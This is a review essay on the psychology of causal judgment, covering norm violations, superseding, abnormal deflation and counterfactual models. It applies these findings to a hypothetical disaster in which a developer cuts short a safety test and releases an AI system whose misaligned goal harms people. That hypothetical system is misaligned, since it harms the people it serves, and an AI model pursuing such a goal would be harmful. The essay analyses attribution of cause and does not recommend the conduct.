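Superseding does not depend on who acted first. The relatives in *Carter v. Towne* were careless after the sale, while Bill stole his bookend the day before Sue bought hers. However, research on causal chains suggests that order often matters.

Kominsky and colleagues summarise several older studies in which people saw the first person in a chain as less of a cause when the second acted voluntarily rather than involuntarily. The usual explanation is that a voluntary act breaks the link between the first person and the outcome. This resembles Hart and Honoré's view of the man who poured petrol on the burning bracken. If the explanation is right, a voluntary act could have this effect even if it was permissible.

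Lagnado and Channon (2008), in *Judgments of cause and blame*, studied how intention and foreseeability affect ratings in sequences of events that end badly. An act that someone did on purpose got higher ratings for both cause and blame than an accidental act or a physical event did. Causal ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total, so a high rating for a deliberate act at the end of a chain need not mean a low one for whoever started it.

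Whether the later event is a human action makes a difference. In *The good, the bad, and the timely*, Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues (2014) give the example of a man who lights a fire in a forest, which makes it possible for a gust of wind to spread smoke through the trees. They cite research by McClure, Hilton and Sutton on sequences in which one event creates the opportunity for another. People named only the later event as the cause when both events were physical, but named both when both were human actions. Other work by Hilton and colleagues found that people favour human actions over physical events as causes wherever they come in the sequence. So the gust of wind does little to reduce the causal role people give the man who lit the fire. The chain studies with AI systems in effect test whether people treat a misaligned system like a physical event or like a human agent.

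The first party can also keep its causal role if the second party's act was foreseeable. In 1868, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court treated the injury as a consequence of the sale, assuming that the sellers knew the boy was unfit to have gunpowder. An ignorant child can be expected to set off an explosion, so his act does not count as interrupting the causal link between the sale and the injury. A developer that releases a system without finishing its tests is in a similar position to the sellers if the tests exist to catch the kind of fault that did the damage.

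### The earlier wrongdoer against the later innocent

The order in which people act and the question of who did wrong can favour different answers, and Reuter and colleagues tested cases where they do. The story about Billy and Suzy was based on their shared-computer story, in which Alice and Zoe log in to the central computer and their two logins together make it send an empty email to an address that does not exist. The answers relevant here come from 1,283 people, who each read one version and said who had caused the outcome. They could choose Alice, Zoe, both, neither or "not sure".

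When the two women logged in at the same time and broke no rule, 81.5% of participants said both had caused the email. When one logged in half an hour after the other, only 39.5% said both, and 43.9% named the later woman alone, even though the women's actions differed only in timing.

In other versions, company policy barred Zoe from logging in during the morning. When she logged in at the same moment as Alice, 80.4% named Zoe alone. When she logged in half an hour before Alice, 62.7% named Zoe alone, 14.7% named Alice alone, and 20.6% named both. Acting first may have reduced Zoe's share, although the change fell just short of the researchers' strict threshold for statistical significance and was far too small to cancel the effect of the broken rule.

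The policy existed so that somebody would always be free to answer the phone, and had nothing to do with emails. This suggests that people could see a developer as a cause of a disaster because it broke rules that had no bearing on it. If the developer released its system early and also missed a deadline for unrelated paperwork, people might hold the missed deadline against it too.

Zoe's login did not lead to Alice's. The two logins were joint causes that happened at different times, and order may matter more when the first act brings about the second. Kominsky and colleagues also point out that a choice between names can't show whether the broken rule made Zoe seem more of a cause or Alice less of one. Their own ratings suggest that it does both.

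Reuter and colleagues also found that when neither woman broke a rule and the simultaneous logins deleted important customer information, 43.2% of participants said that neither had caused it, compared with 11.1% when the result was an empty email. People seem reluctant to name anyone as the cause of a bad outcome when nobody foresaw it and nobody broke a rule. Many people might respond in the same way to an AI disaster that followed a release that complied with every standard.

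### Causes that depend on luck

The idea of sensitivity applies to single agents too. *Causal Responsibility and Robust Causation* (Grinfeld, Lagnado and colleagues, 2020) calls a causal link robust if the act would still have produced the outcome under many background conditions. In the paper's first experiment, 102 people watched a player throw a dart that earned one, two or three rolls of a die, and the player won with a total of six or more. Participants thought the player was more responsible for a win, and more of a cause of it, when the throw had earned more rolls. This held even among wins with a total of exactly six.

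More dice also meant a better chance of winning, so the researchers designed another experiment to separate the two. Job candidates faced an exam on either algorithms or cryptography, without knowing which. Those who spent three days studying both topics had a 50% chance of passing whichever came up. Those who spent three days on one topic had a 70% chance if it came up and a 30% chance if it didn't. If the topics were equally likely, both plans gave a 50% chance overall, but the second plan's chance depended on which topic came up. A computer then chose cryptography. The 20 students who took part rated successful candidates who had studied both topics as more responsible for passing (69.8 out of 100) than those who had studied only cryptography (52.8).

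The students then answered the same questions about a version in which the computer chose algorithms and the head of recruitment switched the topic to cryptography. They rated the candidates as less responsible for passing when another person had intervened. But the researchers always asked about this version second, so the drop could be due to answering the questions a second time.

In a further experiment, 30 students judged responsibility and another 30 judged causation. The first group again gave more responsibility to the successful candidates who had covered both topics. But the second group rated studying as more of a cause of the pass when the candidate had studied only cryptography (76.4) than when the candidate had studied both topics (63.6). Grinfeld and colleagues think that people judge responsibility from the candidate's point of view before the exam, when the topic was still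 unknown, but judge causation in light of what the topic turned out to be.

The more sensitive link got the higher causal rating, but this need not contradict the explanation of superseding. Choosing cryptography violated no norm, and the participants knew that the computer had chosen it, so they had no particular reason to think about other topics it could have chosen. Kominsky and colleagues would presumably expect a different result if the head of recruitment had taken a bribe to choose cryptography.

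When candidates failed, people gave higher ratings to those who had studied only the wrong topic than to those who had studied both, for responsibility (67.2 against 46.9) and for causing the result (67.2 against 36.6). A racing developer is similar in some ways, because it bets that the part of the test it skipped would have found nothing. If it is wrong, people may judge it more responsible for the result, and more of a cause, because it was reckless. The comparison isn't exact, since candidates who had studied the wrong topic also had a worse chance of passing on the day, which may partly explain the ratings.

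### Removing a safeguard

A developer that cuts short a safety test removes something that would have stopped its system's bad goal from doing harm, but it doesn't give the system that goal. Philosophers call this double prevention, because one party prevents another from preventing an outcome. Such cases have long been a problem for theories that explain causation by what would otherwise have happened. The outcome depends equally on whoever started the danger and whoever removed the safeguard, yet people usually see the first as more of a cause.

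In *Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention* (2025), O'Neill, Henne and colleagues used a story set in a crowded bar. Mike accidentally knocks over a bottle. Jack is about to catch it, but Peter bumps into him, and the bottle falls and spills. Each of the 626 participants rated either Mike or Peter on a scale from 0 to 1. When Peter's bump was an accident, Mike's average rating was 0.80 and Peter's was 0.44.

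In two other versions, Peter pushed Jack on purpose, and the researchers varied how likely Jack was to catch the bottle. When Jack was slow and could hardly reach it, Mike scored 0.80 and Peter 0.53. When Jack was a skilled juggler and could reach it easily, the gap narrowed, with Mike at 0.69 and Peter at 0.60. Peter's push makes a difference only if Jack would otherwise have caught the bottle, which is easier to imagine when Jack is a juggler.

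Some theorists explain people's preference for Mike by saying that people look for a physical process, such as a transfer of force, that connects the cause to the outcome. Mike touched the bottle and Peter did not. That theory does not easily explain why Jack's skill affected the ratings of the other two men, since Jack never touched the bottle in any version.

A second experiment had about 2,000 participants and five new stories. In one, paperwork always makes James tired in the afternoon, so he orders a coffee to stay awake, but a bad-tempered barista secretly gives him decaf. When the safeguard was normal, as when James drank coffee every day, participants across the five stories rated the person who removed it 0.82 and the original source of the danger 0.67. When the safeguard was unusual, the ratings were about the same (0.71 and 0.73). The combined evidence was only moderate because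 the stories differed a good deal, but in four of the five, participants clearly rated the person who removed the safeguard higher when it was normal.

In the AI case, the system's misaligned goal corresponds to the falling bottle, and the staff running the test correspond to Jack. The executive who orders the release before they have finished corresponds to Peter. These results suggest that people would see the executive as more of a cause if the company always ran the full test and the test was good at finding faults, and as less of a cause if such tests were rare or unreliable. If every company in an industry skipped safety tests, people might therefore see each company as less of a cause, because a finished test would be harder to imagine. The pen studies suggested the opposite about a developer with a long record of shortened tests. No experiment has tested which effect would be stronger.

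### The developer, the system and the customer

The two lines of research agree when a later party does wrong on purpose. Suppose a hospital installs the system and deliberately turns off the monitoring that the developer's instructions require, and patients die as a result. The hospital's act is later, voluntary and wrong. It also leads people to imagine the hospital leaving the monitoring on, in which case the release would not have been enough to kill anyone. Both lines predict that people would see the developer as less of a cause, much as the court saw the gunpowder sellers.

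The chain studies and superseding point to different answers if the hospital followed the instructions. The hospital still acted later than the developer and by its own choice, which in the chain studies tends to reduce the earlier party's role. But only the developer broke a norm, so superseding should reduce the hospital's role instead. The results about Alice and Zoe support superseding, at least for harmless emails and a gap of half an hour.

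The two lines of research also make different predictions about the system itself if people regard it as a machine. The board game experiment showed that superseding can happen without an agent, so a malfunction could reduce the causal role of the early release, just as an improbable dice roll reduced the coin's. The chain research suggests that people would instead trace a mechanical failure back to the humans behind it. If people thought the system made its own choices, both lines would predict a smaller role for the developer.

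Superseding could just as well work in the other direction, with the developer's wrongdoing reducing the causal role given to the system. Because the early release was wrong, people imagine the company finishing its test and not releasing the faulty system. The misaligned goal would then hurt nobody, so it too may seem less of a cause. Each violation could raise its own causal rating and lower the other's, and the experiments give no simple rule for the combined effect.

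The developer and the system are also harder to treat as two separate parties. Bill and Sue had no control over each other, and nothing in the story made it Sue's job to stop Bill from stealing. But the developer built the system whose goal went wrong, so to imagine the system behaving as it should, people may have to imagine the developer building it better. The fault might then reduce the role they give to the release while increasing the role they give to the developer for how it built the system. The fault would be more likely to reduce the role given to a company that had bought the system from a supplier, because people could imagine the supplier doing its job properly while the company did exactly what it did.

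## What changes when either cause would have been enough?

Breaking a norm makes someone seem more of a cause when an outcome needs two causes, but tends to make them seem less of one in a disjunctive structure, where either cause is enough. Psychologists call the second effect abnormal deflation. Apparently nobody had predicted it until 2017, when Icard and colleagues derived it from a formula and then found it in two experiments. The formula also gives scores for cases like the AI disaster, in which both the developer and its system may have broken a norm.

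### The rule-breaker who seems less of a cause

In the 2015 motion-detector experiment, Billy sometimes disobeyed his boss, but participants rated only Suzy. Icard and colleagues reused the story and asked about Billy instead. They also wrote three new stories, in which Billy ignores a signal and a bridge collapses, violates a company policy and information disappears from a network, or steals from a friend and a car starts. Suzy behaves properly in every version. The versions differ in whether Billy does too, and in whether the outcome needs both of them or only one. Each participant read one version and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that Billy caused the outcome.

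The researchers analysed answers from 426 people. When the outcome needed both Billy and Suzy, breaking the norm raised Billy's average rating from 3.37 to 5.61, which is the familiar abnormal inflation. When either person alone was enough, breaking the norm lowered his average from 4.18 to 3.25. The size of the increase differed reliably between the four stories, but the size of the decrease did not. The increase was smallest in the story about the car, where the outcome was good, and the researchers suggest that people may also be reluctant to credit a wrongdoer with a good result.

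The second experiment, with answers from 370 people, replaced misconduct with unlikely events. When the outcome needed both causes, participants rated an unlikely event 5.58 on average and a likely one 4.58. When either cause was enough, the averages were 3.89 for an unlikely event and 4.67 for a likely one.

Misconduct therefore raised ratings more than twice as much as unlikelihood did (2.24 points versus 1.00), but the two lowered ratings by similar amounts (0.93 and 0.78). The decrease is hard to explain if people simply name whoever most deserves blame, because Billy behaves just as badly when one person is enough.

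### Later studies

Most later tests have asked people to choose between two causes instead of rating one. Tobias Gerstenberg and Thomas Icard (2020) showed people videos of two billiard balls, each heading for a barrier. One barrier let a ball through 80% of the time and the other only 20%. In the final video both balls got through, and a third ball went through a gate as a result. When both balls were needed to move the third, people tended to say that it went through because of the ball that was unlikely to pass its barrier. When either ball was enough, they tended to name the likely one.

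In *Inference From Explanation*, Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg used the billiard balls again, along with an animated version of the motion-detector story. Among 154 people, 89% chose the abnormal cause when the outcome needed both causes, but only 32% chose it when either was enough. Whether the abnormal cause was an unlikely ball or a disobedient employee made no reliable difference.

Icard worked on both of these studies, so a test by other researchers is useful. In *Does normality influence children's causal selections?*, Ozdemir and Walker showed people a music box powered by spinning stars, some more reliable than others. When one star spinning, or one star failing, was enough to produce the outcome, adults chose the more expected event as the cause 79% of the time in one experiment and 86% in another. When the outcome needed both, they chose the less expected event 78% and 67% of the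 time, and the second figure was not reliably above half, so the reversal was at least as dependable here as the older effect.

The children in these two experiments, aged five to seven, did not show this pattern. Of 64 children, 61 chose the more expected event regardless of how the causes combined. In a third experiment, with billiard balls, children named the abnormal cause more often when the outcome needed both causes than when either was enough. Young children may need to see how a mechanism works before its structure affects their answers. Five-year-olds were earlier found to pick out the rule-breaker in a version of the pen story, but these results suggest they may do so because he was naughty.

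A choice between two causes is weaker evidence of deflation than a rating, because someone who chooses the normal cause may see the abnormal one as less causal or the normal one as more causal. The 2015 experiments make the first explanation more likely, since Billy's misbehavior hardly changed Suzy's rating when either person alone was enough. The reversal in people's choices has replicated well, but the best evidence that the norm-breaker's own rating falls still comes from the two 2017 experiments.

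The music box also shows that the same machine can have either structure, depending on which outcome is being explained. A box that plays only when two stars spin will be silent if either one doesn't. Similarly, the AI disaster needed both an early release and a misaligned goal, so either a finished test or a sound goal would have prevented it. If a developer took both precautions and nobody came to harm, people explaining the good result might favour whichever precaution was more usual.

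### Where the formula comes from

Icard and colleagues start from necessity and sufficiency, which also appear in the explanation of superseding, but treat the two differently. People test necessity by removing the cause while keeping the actual circumstances, and sufficiency by keeping the cause while letting the circumstances vary.

There are too many alternatives for anyone to consider them all, so the researchers suppose that people sample a few. Each time, a person imagines the situation again. If the cause is absent, the person checks whether it was necessary, and if it is present, whether it was sufficient. Each successful check scores 1 and each failure 0, and the average over many checks is the strength of the cause.

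In the formula, C is the cause that someone is judging and A is the other cause. P(C) is the chance, from 0 to 1, that a person imagining the situation again will imagine C happening, and P(A) is the same for A. The chance of imagining the situation without C is therefore 1 − P(C). The general formula is:

strength of C = (1 − P(C)) × necessity + P(C) × sufficiency

P(C) depends on what ought to happen as well as on what usually happens, so it is not a forecast. Icard and Knobe (2016) point out in *Causality, Normality, and Sampling Propensity* that someone who thinks the police almost never respect defendants' rights may still readily imagine an officer respecting them, because that would be the right thing to do. P(C) is therefore low when C violates either kind of norm.

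If the outcome needs both causes, it never happens without C, so necessity is 1. With C, it happens only if A does too, so sufficiency is P(A). This gives:

strength of C = (1 − P(C)) × 1 + P(C) × P(A) = P(C)P(A) − P(C) + 1

If either cause is enough, the outcome would have happened without C because A was there, so necessity is 0. C also guarantees the outcome by itself, so sufficiency is 1. This gives:

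strength of C = (1 − P(C)) × 0 + P(C) × 1 = P(C)

The first result accounts for both inflation and superseding. When C violates a norm, people mostly imagine the situation without C and find that it was necessary. When A violates a norm, people tend to imagine A not happening, and C then seems less sufficient. The second result doesn't include A, which fits the finding that Billy's disobedience doesn't affect Suzy's rating when one person is enough. It is just P(C), which is lower when C violates a norm, so the violator should get a lower rating.

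Icard and Knobe devised the formula to account for inflation, superseding and the absence of superseding when either cause is enough. The formula also predicted deflation, so finding deflation was better evidence for it than another fit to known results would have been. The older measures of causal strength that Icard and colleagues examined did not predict deflation. One of them measures how much C raises the probability of the outcome. For joint causes this equals P(A), which does not depend on how normal C is, so the measure does not predict inflation either.

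The formula is worse at predicting how far ratings move. Suppose a violation lowers P(C) by d. When either cause is enough, C's strength falls by d. When the outcome needs both, C's strength rises by d × (1 − P(A)), so the increase should never be larger than the decrease. But misconduct raised Billy's rating by 2.24 points when both causes were needed and lowered it by only 0.93 when either was enough. Ratings need not change in exact proportion to strength, and the researchers claimed to predict only the direction of each change. They also acknowledged that they did not test whether people really sample possibilities this way.

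### Scores for the AI disaster

We can apply the formula to the AI disaster using invented values of P, 0.9 for a normal event and 0.1 for a violation. The harm needed both the early release and the system's behaviour, and the calculation treats these as independent.

If only the AI's behaviour counts as a violation, perhaps because every developer releases systems this early and nobody objects, then P(C) is 0.1 and P(A) is 0.9 for the AI, and its score is 0.09 − 0.1 + 1 = 0.99. The developer's values are reversed, so its score is 0.09 − 0.9 + 1 = 0.19. If the early release is also a violation, both values are 0.1 and each party scores 0.01 − 0.1 + 1 = 0.91. The developer's score rises from 0.19 to 0.91 only because an observer now thinks it should have waited.

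These numbers are scores, not shares of blame, so a developer with a score of 0.91 isn't 91% to blame. Shares would add up to 1, but these scores add up to 1.18 in the first case and 1.82 in the second. In *Degrees of Token Causality*, Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026) argue from a large body of psychological research that people think of causes in degrees, although some philosophers deny that one cause of a particular event can be more of a cause than another.

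The second version of the formula applies when either cause would have been enough. Suppose two companies' AI systems each make so many automated calls to an emergency number that either company's calls alone would have blocked the line. One company had a permit for the calls and the other did not. The formula gives 0.9 to the company with the permit and 0.1 to the other. People who gave these answers would be calling the company with the permit more of a cause, but not necessarily more to blame. A developer that says a rival would have released a similar system anyway is describing a different situation, because the rival's release never happened.

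The calculation treats the developer and its AI as independent causes, which is its least realistic assumption because the developer built the AI. An observer might instead treat everything the developer did, from the careless training to the early release, as one cause. If that conduct was both necessary for the harm and enough to produce it, the developer's score is 1, however normal the conduct was. The score could therefore be 0.19 or 1, depending on whether the observer regards the AI's behaviour as a second cause or as part of what the developer did.

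### When both parties break a norm

Many observers would probably see a violation in both the early release and the AI's behaviour. The formula predicts that a violation will affect the violator's rating more in such cases, where the other party is also in the wrong. Breaking a norm raises a party's score from 0.19 to 0.91 if the other party broke one too, but only from 0.91 to 0.99 if the other party behaved properly. The other party's wrongdoing should also lower an offender's rating less than an innocent party's, since the offender's score drops from 0.99 to 0.91 and the innocent party's from 0.91 to 0.19.

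Gill and colleagues designed their experiments about Sam and Brook, and about the misplaced wires, to test this prediction. As the formula predicts, breaking the norm raised Sam's rating more when Brook had broken it too. Brook's misconduct lowered Sam's rating by 0.88 points if Sam had followed the norm and by 0.43 if he had broken it. For the malfunctioning parts, the reductions were 1.49 and 0.92. *Inflated inflation and superseded supersession*, an early version of the work from 2019, reported the same two patterns among 1,008 people.

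So a second wrongdoer lowers the first one's causal rating, but only about half as much as a wrongdoer lowers an innocent person's, or a little over 60% as much in the case of the parts. If the developer and its AI are both in the wrong, the AI's fault should lower the developer's causal rating somewhat, but not nearly as much as if the developer had followed every rule.

The direction of these results supports the formula, but the invented values exaggerate the contrast. With those values, a violation counts nine times as much when the other party is also in the wrong (0.72 against 0.08), whereas in the stories about Sam it counted only about a fifth more. Values closer together would fit better, but the formula does not specify which to use.

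The experiments are also hard to reconcile with the view that people have a fixed amount of causation to assign. Breaking the norm raised a person's rating more when the other person had broken it too. If the total were fixed, the other person's rating should also have fallen more in that case, but it fell less.

With values of 0.9 and 0.1, the formula gives each party 0.91 both when both break a norm and when neither does, so it predicts no difference between the two cases. Gill and colleagues found almost none for the part, whose rating was only 0.06 points higher when both parts were out of order than when both worked properly. But Sam's rating was 1.87 points higher when both people had misbehaved than when neither had. Other values could produce such a gap. For example, if P is 0.6 for a proper act, each party scores 0.76 when neither breaks a norm. Alternatively, something else about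 human misconduct may raise the ratings, such as a wish to hold people to account.

### Correlations and rankings

Other models also assume that people compare what happened with imagined alternatives, but they combine the alternatives differently. Quillien and Lucas (2023) propose that people imagine possibilities that were likely beforehand and not too different from what happened, then judge how strongly the cause and the outcome go together across them. In many cases the measure is a correlation, which is close to 1 if the outcome almost always occurs with the cause and almost never without it, and 0 if the two are unrelated.

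A simple version of this model ignores the requirement to stay close to what happened. For joint causes, the correlation is then √[P(A)(1 − P(C)) / (1 − P(A)P(C))]. The invented values give the following scores for the AI disaster, shown beside those from the formula of Icard and colleagues.

| Who broke a norm | Developer, formula | AI, formula | Developer, correlation | AI, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
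| Neither | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Only the AI | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| Only the developer | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The two models nearly agree when one party breaks a norm, but not when both do. If both violations are rare in the imagined possibilities, the early release usually occurs without a misaligned system and does no harm, so the release and the harm are only weakly correlated. As long as the two parties have the same values, the simple correlation model always gives each a lower score when both break a norm than when neither does, but Sam's rating was clearly higher when both did.

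Gill and colleagues found that the correlation model can reproduce their main result only under special assumptions. For example, people might find it harder to imagine Sam borrowing the library book properly than Brook doing so. A defender of the model could also say that it explains judgments about statistical norms, and that a different process explains judgments about people who break rules.

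The models also make different predictions about Suzy when one person is enough to set off the motion detector. On the correlation model, if people imagine Billy staying away, the alarm depends more on whether Suzy comes in, so his disobedience should raise her rating. The other formula predicts no change, and experiments in 2015 found none, either for Suzy or for the coin in the board game.

An older approach ranks possibilities by how normal they are, without assigning numbers. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, adopted the observation that people more readily imagine changing the exceptional parts of a sequence of events than the routine ones. Halpern and Hitchcock, in *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), then graded a cause by the normality of a possibility in which the outcome fails to occur because the cause is absent, with more normal possibilities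 giving higher grades.

One would grade the early release by imagining that the developer finishes its test while the system still has the wrong goal. One would grade the AI's behaviour by imagining the same early release of a system that behaves as intended. If only the AI broke a norm, the second imagined case is more normal, so the AI's behaviour is the better cause. If the developer broke one too, each imagined case removes one violation and leaves the other. An observer who thinks racing is worse than a technical fault may then rank the two cases differently from one who thinks the opposite. The approach can therefore explain why people who agree on the facts may disagree about the cause.

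A ranking doesn't determine how much a rating should change from one story to another, so Gill and colleagues extended the account by giving each possibility a degree of normality. The extended account can match their results only if those degrees satisfy a particular inequality, and it is an open question whether there is any independent reason to expect that they do. The account also has difficulty explaining deflation. When either cause is enough, the outcome fails to occur only if both are absent, and that possibility is the same whichever cause is being rated. As it stands, the ranking therefore gives no reason to favour the normal cause.

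### Choosing a cause for a listener

People usually name causes in conversation, and some researchers think this explains which ones they choose. Kirfel and colleagues give the example of a student who must pass both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school but knows only one of them well. If she says she got in because she passed anatomy, a listener will probably guess that anatomy was her weaker subject.

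To test such guesses, the researchers told participants that a man called Ben had seen two causes produce an outcome and had named one of them. Participants then judged whether he had named the normal or the abnormal cause, using a 100-point scale on which higher numbers favoured the abnormal one. Their answers averaged 84.6 when the outcome needed both causes and 41.4, slightly towards the normal cause, when either was enough. In a further experiment, people who knew whether the named cause was normal could infer whether the outcome had needed both causes.

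A headline that blames a disaster on an early release could therefore affect what readers believe about how the causes combined, as well as whether someone broke a norm. Readers who already know that the developer broke the rules may infer that the disaster would not have happened without the early release, even if that is still disputed.

In *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) propose that a good explanation is one that helps the listener make better decisions. In one of their examples, a house burns down in a fire that needed both a thatched roof and a drought. A neighbour who is thinking of replacing his own thatched roof asks why it happened. The drought was just as necessary, but hearing about the thatch will help him decide whether to replace his roof.

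Speakers often don't know what the listener will have to decide, so the paper also describes a general test, a game in which the listener faces different versions of the situation. The listener picks one factor to change and wins if the change alters the outcome. If the outcome needs both causes, changing one cause, C, makes a difference only when the other, A, is present, so the chance of winning is P(A). If only the AI's behaviour was abnormal, then with the invented values a listener who picks the AI's behaviour wins 90% of the time, and one who picks the release wins 10%.

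If either cause is enough, changing C makes a difference only when A is absent, so the chance of winning is 1 − P(A). Changing the normal cause now wins 90% of the time, and changing the abnormal one wins 10%. A helpful speaker would name the abnormal cause when both are needed and the normal cause when either is enough, and people tend to do the same.

In this game, the value of naming C depends on how normal the other cause is, but not on how normal C is. That may explain a choice between two causes, but it does not explain why Billy's own rating changes with his behaviour when Suzy does the same thing in every version.

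Unlike the formula and the correlation model, the approach of Harding and colleagues also predicts that the best cause to name depends on who is asking, even if the facts and norms stay the same. After an AI disaster, a legislator who can require longer tests would find it more useful to hear about the early release, while an engineer who trains AI systems would find it more useful to hear about the misaligned goal. The rating experiments described here did not vary what the listener needed to know.

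### Tests with exact probabilities

Comparing one likely event with one unlikely event can show which way ratings change, but it can't distinguish well between models that predict the same direction. In *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2019) therefore measured ratings across a range of probabilities. Participants saw urns of coloured balls that showed how likely each of two events was, and each completed five trials with different pairs of probabilities. The direction of the changes matched earlier findings, but existing theories described some of the patterns poorly. An early version of the correlation model later fitted these ratings better than the other models available.

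Gill and colleagues searched the same data for the pattern they had found with two wrongdoers. They didn't find it, even in the trials with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, where the formula of Icard and colleagues predicts the strongest effect. So the formula does better than the correlation model with stories about broken norms, but worse with urns.

One possible reason is that broken rules and unlikely events affect people's judgments differently. Another is that people treat an urn as a mathematical puzzle and stop using their ordinary way of thinking about causes. A study using a story about unlikely events could help separate these explanations, but it would need a very large sample. Gill and colleagues estimate that even with moral norms, a study needs about 1,500 people for an 80% chance of detecting the pattern, and statistical norms have less than half as much effect on ratings in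 stories. Most people would learn about an AI disaster as a story about who did what, so the results from stories are probably the better guide to their reactions.

*Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment in which causes only made their effects more likely, and some causes came earlier than others. Participants judged how events might have turned out differently and which cause was responsible. A new sampling model, which specifies the mental steps behind each judgment, did as well as the leading models, but all of them failed in some respect. An early AI release also comes some time before the harm and only makes it more likely, so predictions of exact scores for a real AI disaster would be less reliable than predictions of whether those scores go up or down.

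## Do these judgments track causation or blame?

Mark is rollerblading on a footpath and Lauren is walking ahead of him. A cat jumps out and startles her, she steps into his lane, and they collide. When researchers ask what caused the accident, most people name the cat. If a rule bans rollerblading on the path, most people name Mark. *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias* (Güver and Kneer, 2025) opens with these two stories because the rule changes only whether Mark should have been there, not how the collision happened.

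According to the counterfactual account, which the formula and the correlation model both develop, the rule leads people to imagine Mark staying off the path and notice that he and Lauren would then not have collided. According to three rival explanations, people who call Mark the cause are expressing some view about his blame or responsibility. If one of these rivals is right, a poll about what caused an AI disaster would largely measure who people think deserves blame for it.

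### Wanting to blame someone

According to the psychologist Mark Alicke's culpable control model, people who disapprove of what someone did want to blame him, and they exaggerate his causal role to justify the blame. On this view the word "cause" has a purely descriptive meaning, and people who let a broken rule affect their causal ratings are making a mistake.

Livengood and Rose describe a 2011 experiment by Alicke, Rose and Dori Bloom in which a Mr Turnbull shoots Edward Poole in the chest at Turnbull's house. Participants read that Poole was either a physician house-sitting for the family or an ex-convict who had broken in. The researchers also varied the medical facts: the shot killed Poole instantly, it killed him when he already had an inoperable brain tumour, or he had an aneurysm at almost the moment he was shot.

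Whether Poole was a house-sitter or a burglar affected how much participants thought Turnbull had caused his death, although the death depended on the shot in the same way in both cases. Once the researchers controlled for how much each participant blamed Turnbull, Poole's character no longer affected the causal ratings. They concluded that participants had blamed Turnbull first and then judged the cause.

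The study's weakness is that the researchers could randomize Poole's character but not how much blame participants assigned. A defender of the counterfactual account can say that shooting a house-sitter is more clearly wrong than shooting an intruder, which makes it easier to imagine Turnbull not shooting. The blame rating may then just be a good measure of how wrong participants thought the shooting was.

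### What people mean by "cause"

Sytsma, Livengood and Rose think the ordinary word "cause" is partly normative, so that "Mark caused the accident" means something close to "Mark is responsible for the accident". On this view, someone who calls a rule-breaker more of a cause is using the word correctly.

This view and Alicke's make different predictions about irrelevant facts. A person's gender or general character, for example, has no bearing on whether he is responsible for a car crash. If people are applying a normative concept properly, such facts should not change their causal ratings unless people infer something relevant from them. If people are looking for an excuse to blame, as Alicke holds, anything that makes the person unlikeable should raise those ratings.

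An experiment Alicke published in 1992 seemed to favour his own view. A driver speeds home to hide something from his parents, either their anniversary present or a vial of cocaine, and collides with another car. Participants rated the driver as more of a cause when he was hiding cocaine. Sytsma reran the study several times and found that people also thought the man with the cocaine was a worse driver, which is relevant to a crash. According to Güver and Kneer, Sytsma also found that a broken norm had only a marginal direct effect on causal ratings once he controlled for what the agent knew and wanted.

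Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann suggest that the effect of a broken norm comes from how people interpret the experimenter's question. "Did Mark cause the accident?" can be a question about the mechanism or about who is accountable. A participant who has learned exactly how the accident happened, and that somebody broke a rule, may reasonably assume that the researcher is asking about accountability. If so, the rule would not affect the participant's beliefs about causation itself.

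If so, the effect of norms should disappear when the task is plainly about the mechanism. In *Highlighting the Causal Meaning of Causal Test Questions in Contexts of Norm Violations* (Samland and Waldmann, 2015), participants had to learn what caused an outcome from a series of trials, and norms no longer influenced their causal judgments. Gill and colleagues cite two other studies that randomly assigned people to receive the information as a story or in quantitative form, and norms mattered only in the story.

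This is good evidence that the format matters, but it doesn't show why. As with the urns, working from data may have changed how people thought about causes as well as how they read the question. After an AI disaster, an engineer who compared hundreds of releases, with and without a full safety test, would resemble the participants who learned from trials, while almost everyone else would learn what happened from a story.

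### Good outcomes and future ones

People blame someone only for something bad, so the experiment in which Billy's forbidden login deleted some viruses is hard for Alicke to explain. He thinks a desire to praise can also distort causal judgments, but that should have raised Suzy's causal rating, which instead fell. Abnormal deflation is a similar problem for any account based on blame.

Judgments about outcomes that have not happened yet provide another test. If people adjust their causal judgments to suit their reaction to a harm, a broken norm should make no difference before any harm has happened. Henne, O'Neill and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments*, using animated videos in which two balls collide and one heads towards a goal, while a paddle either blocks one route or stays where it is. Before each video, participants read either that the balls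 were not supposed to collide or that the paddle was not supposed to do what it then did. The video stopped before the ball reached the goal, and participants chose what "will cause" it to get there.

The 275 people in the first experiment tended to choose whichever event broke the norm. The norm multiplied the odds of that choice by about 14 in one video, 9 in another and 3 in the third. Two further experiments, with 359 and 365 people, found the same tendency. In the third experiment, the researchers also varied the order of the two events, and people favoured the more recent one as well.

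People sometimes see moving shapes as characters, so Henne and colleagues ran a fourth experiment to check whether this explained the results. Half of the 211 participants saw balls with faces that people supposedly controlled, and the other half read that the balls were mechanical objects obeying the laws of physics. No rule applied, and an event was abnormal only because it had not happened in five earlier videos. Participants thought the balls with faces had collided more intentionally, but they still chose the abnormal event, and the faces made no reliable difference to how often they did so (p = .09). A modest difference remains possible with a sample of this size.

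Henne and colleagues acknowledge that a defender of Alicke's model could appeal to the blame people expect to feel later. That reply would work better for a looming car crash than for a ball rolling into a goal, which nobody minds. The fourth experiment offers more support for Sytsma's view. When the researchers included participants' ratings of the ball's responsibility in their analysis, the effect of the norm was no longer statistically significant. But participants rated the ball about equally responsible whether a person or the laws of physics controlled it, so they may have taken "responsible" to mean only "the cause". If so, the ratings were in effect a second measure of the judgment the researchers were trying to explain.

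These results matter for AI because much of the public argument is about disasters that have not happened. People who disagree about whether racing is wrong may therefore disagree about what will cause a disaster, just as they would about the cause of a past one.

### Breaking a rule without knowing it

Ignorance often excuses people from blame, but it doesn't change what would have happened if they had acted differently. We can therefore test whether causal ratings track blame by checking whether ignorance affects them. Samland, Josephs and colleagues (2016) used this test in two experiments with five-year-olds and adults, in which an agent either knew or didn't know that she was breaking a norm (*The role of prescriptive norms and knowledge in children's and adults' causal selection*).

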